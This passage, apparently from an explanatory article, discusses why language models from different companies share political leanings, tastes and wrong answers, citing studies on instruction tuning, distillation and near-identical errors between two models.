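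It is harder to judge whether developers intended the political opinions that models share. Barmettler cites research by Faulborn and colleagues in which instruction tuning moved base models from near the political center to the left. This suggests when the shift happens, but not why. It could come from the raters' own views, or from deliberate choices with political side effects, such as avoiding offensive language.

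Shared mistakes are the clearest case of unintended agreement on something that matters, because developers train models to avoid wrong answers. The preference for names that start with a vowel is probably unintended too, but it has few consequences.

None of these studies traced a taste or an opinion from one company's model to another's. Subliminal learning is a weak explanation because it barely works between independently trained models. Ordinary distillation doesn't necessarily pass on opinions either. After training on Claude's answers, the Qwen model called itself Claude but still gave its original answer about Taiwan.

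Kim and colleagues found that Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 chose the same wrong option on 99.87% of the questions that both missed, although the researchers knew of no public link between the two. Agreement that close suggests a common origin. Other pairs typically agree on 60% of the questions they both miss, which similar training text or tempting wrong options could explain without any copying.
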